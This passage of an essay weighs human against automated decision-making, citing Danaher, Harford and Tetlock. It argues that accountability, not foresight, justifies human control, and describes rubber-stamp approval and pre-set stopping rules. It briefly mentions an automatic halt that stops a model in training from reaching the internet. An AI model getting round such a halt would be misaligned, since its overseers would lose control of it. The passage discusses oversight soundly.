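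Others want people to keep making the decisions for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. The philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that public decisions lose legitimacy if they come from systems that citizens can't understand or take part in, even when the results are good. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, adds that much of the value of forecasting and scenario planning comes from doing them, because experts and decision-makers who work through possible futures together learn something they would miss by reading a finished forecast. He cites research by Philip Tetlock and colleagues that found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

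A good reason for human control is that citizens can question and remove the people who decide, and those people can withdraw a system that goes wrong. Human foresight is a weaker reason, because people have no experience of an unprecedented situation either, and experts badly misjudged both the inflation of 2021 and the progress of AI. A rule that a human must approve each decision doesn't secure these safeguards by itself. An official who receives 600 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, and will mostly approve decisions the system has already made.

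As a compromise, people can take their time setting the goals, limits and stopping rules in advance, and faster systems can then apply them. OpenAI's automatic halt works this way, since people had already decided that a model in training should not reach the internet. But such rules cover only the situations people anticipated. In Savage's terms, they make part of a large world small, and somebody still has to be ready to make decisions when events fall outside that part.
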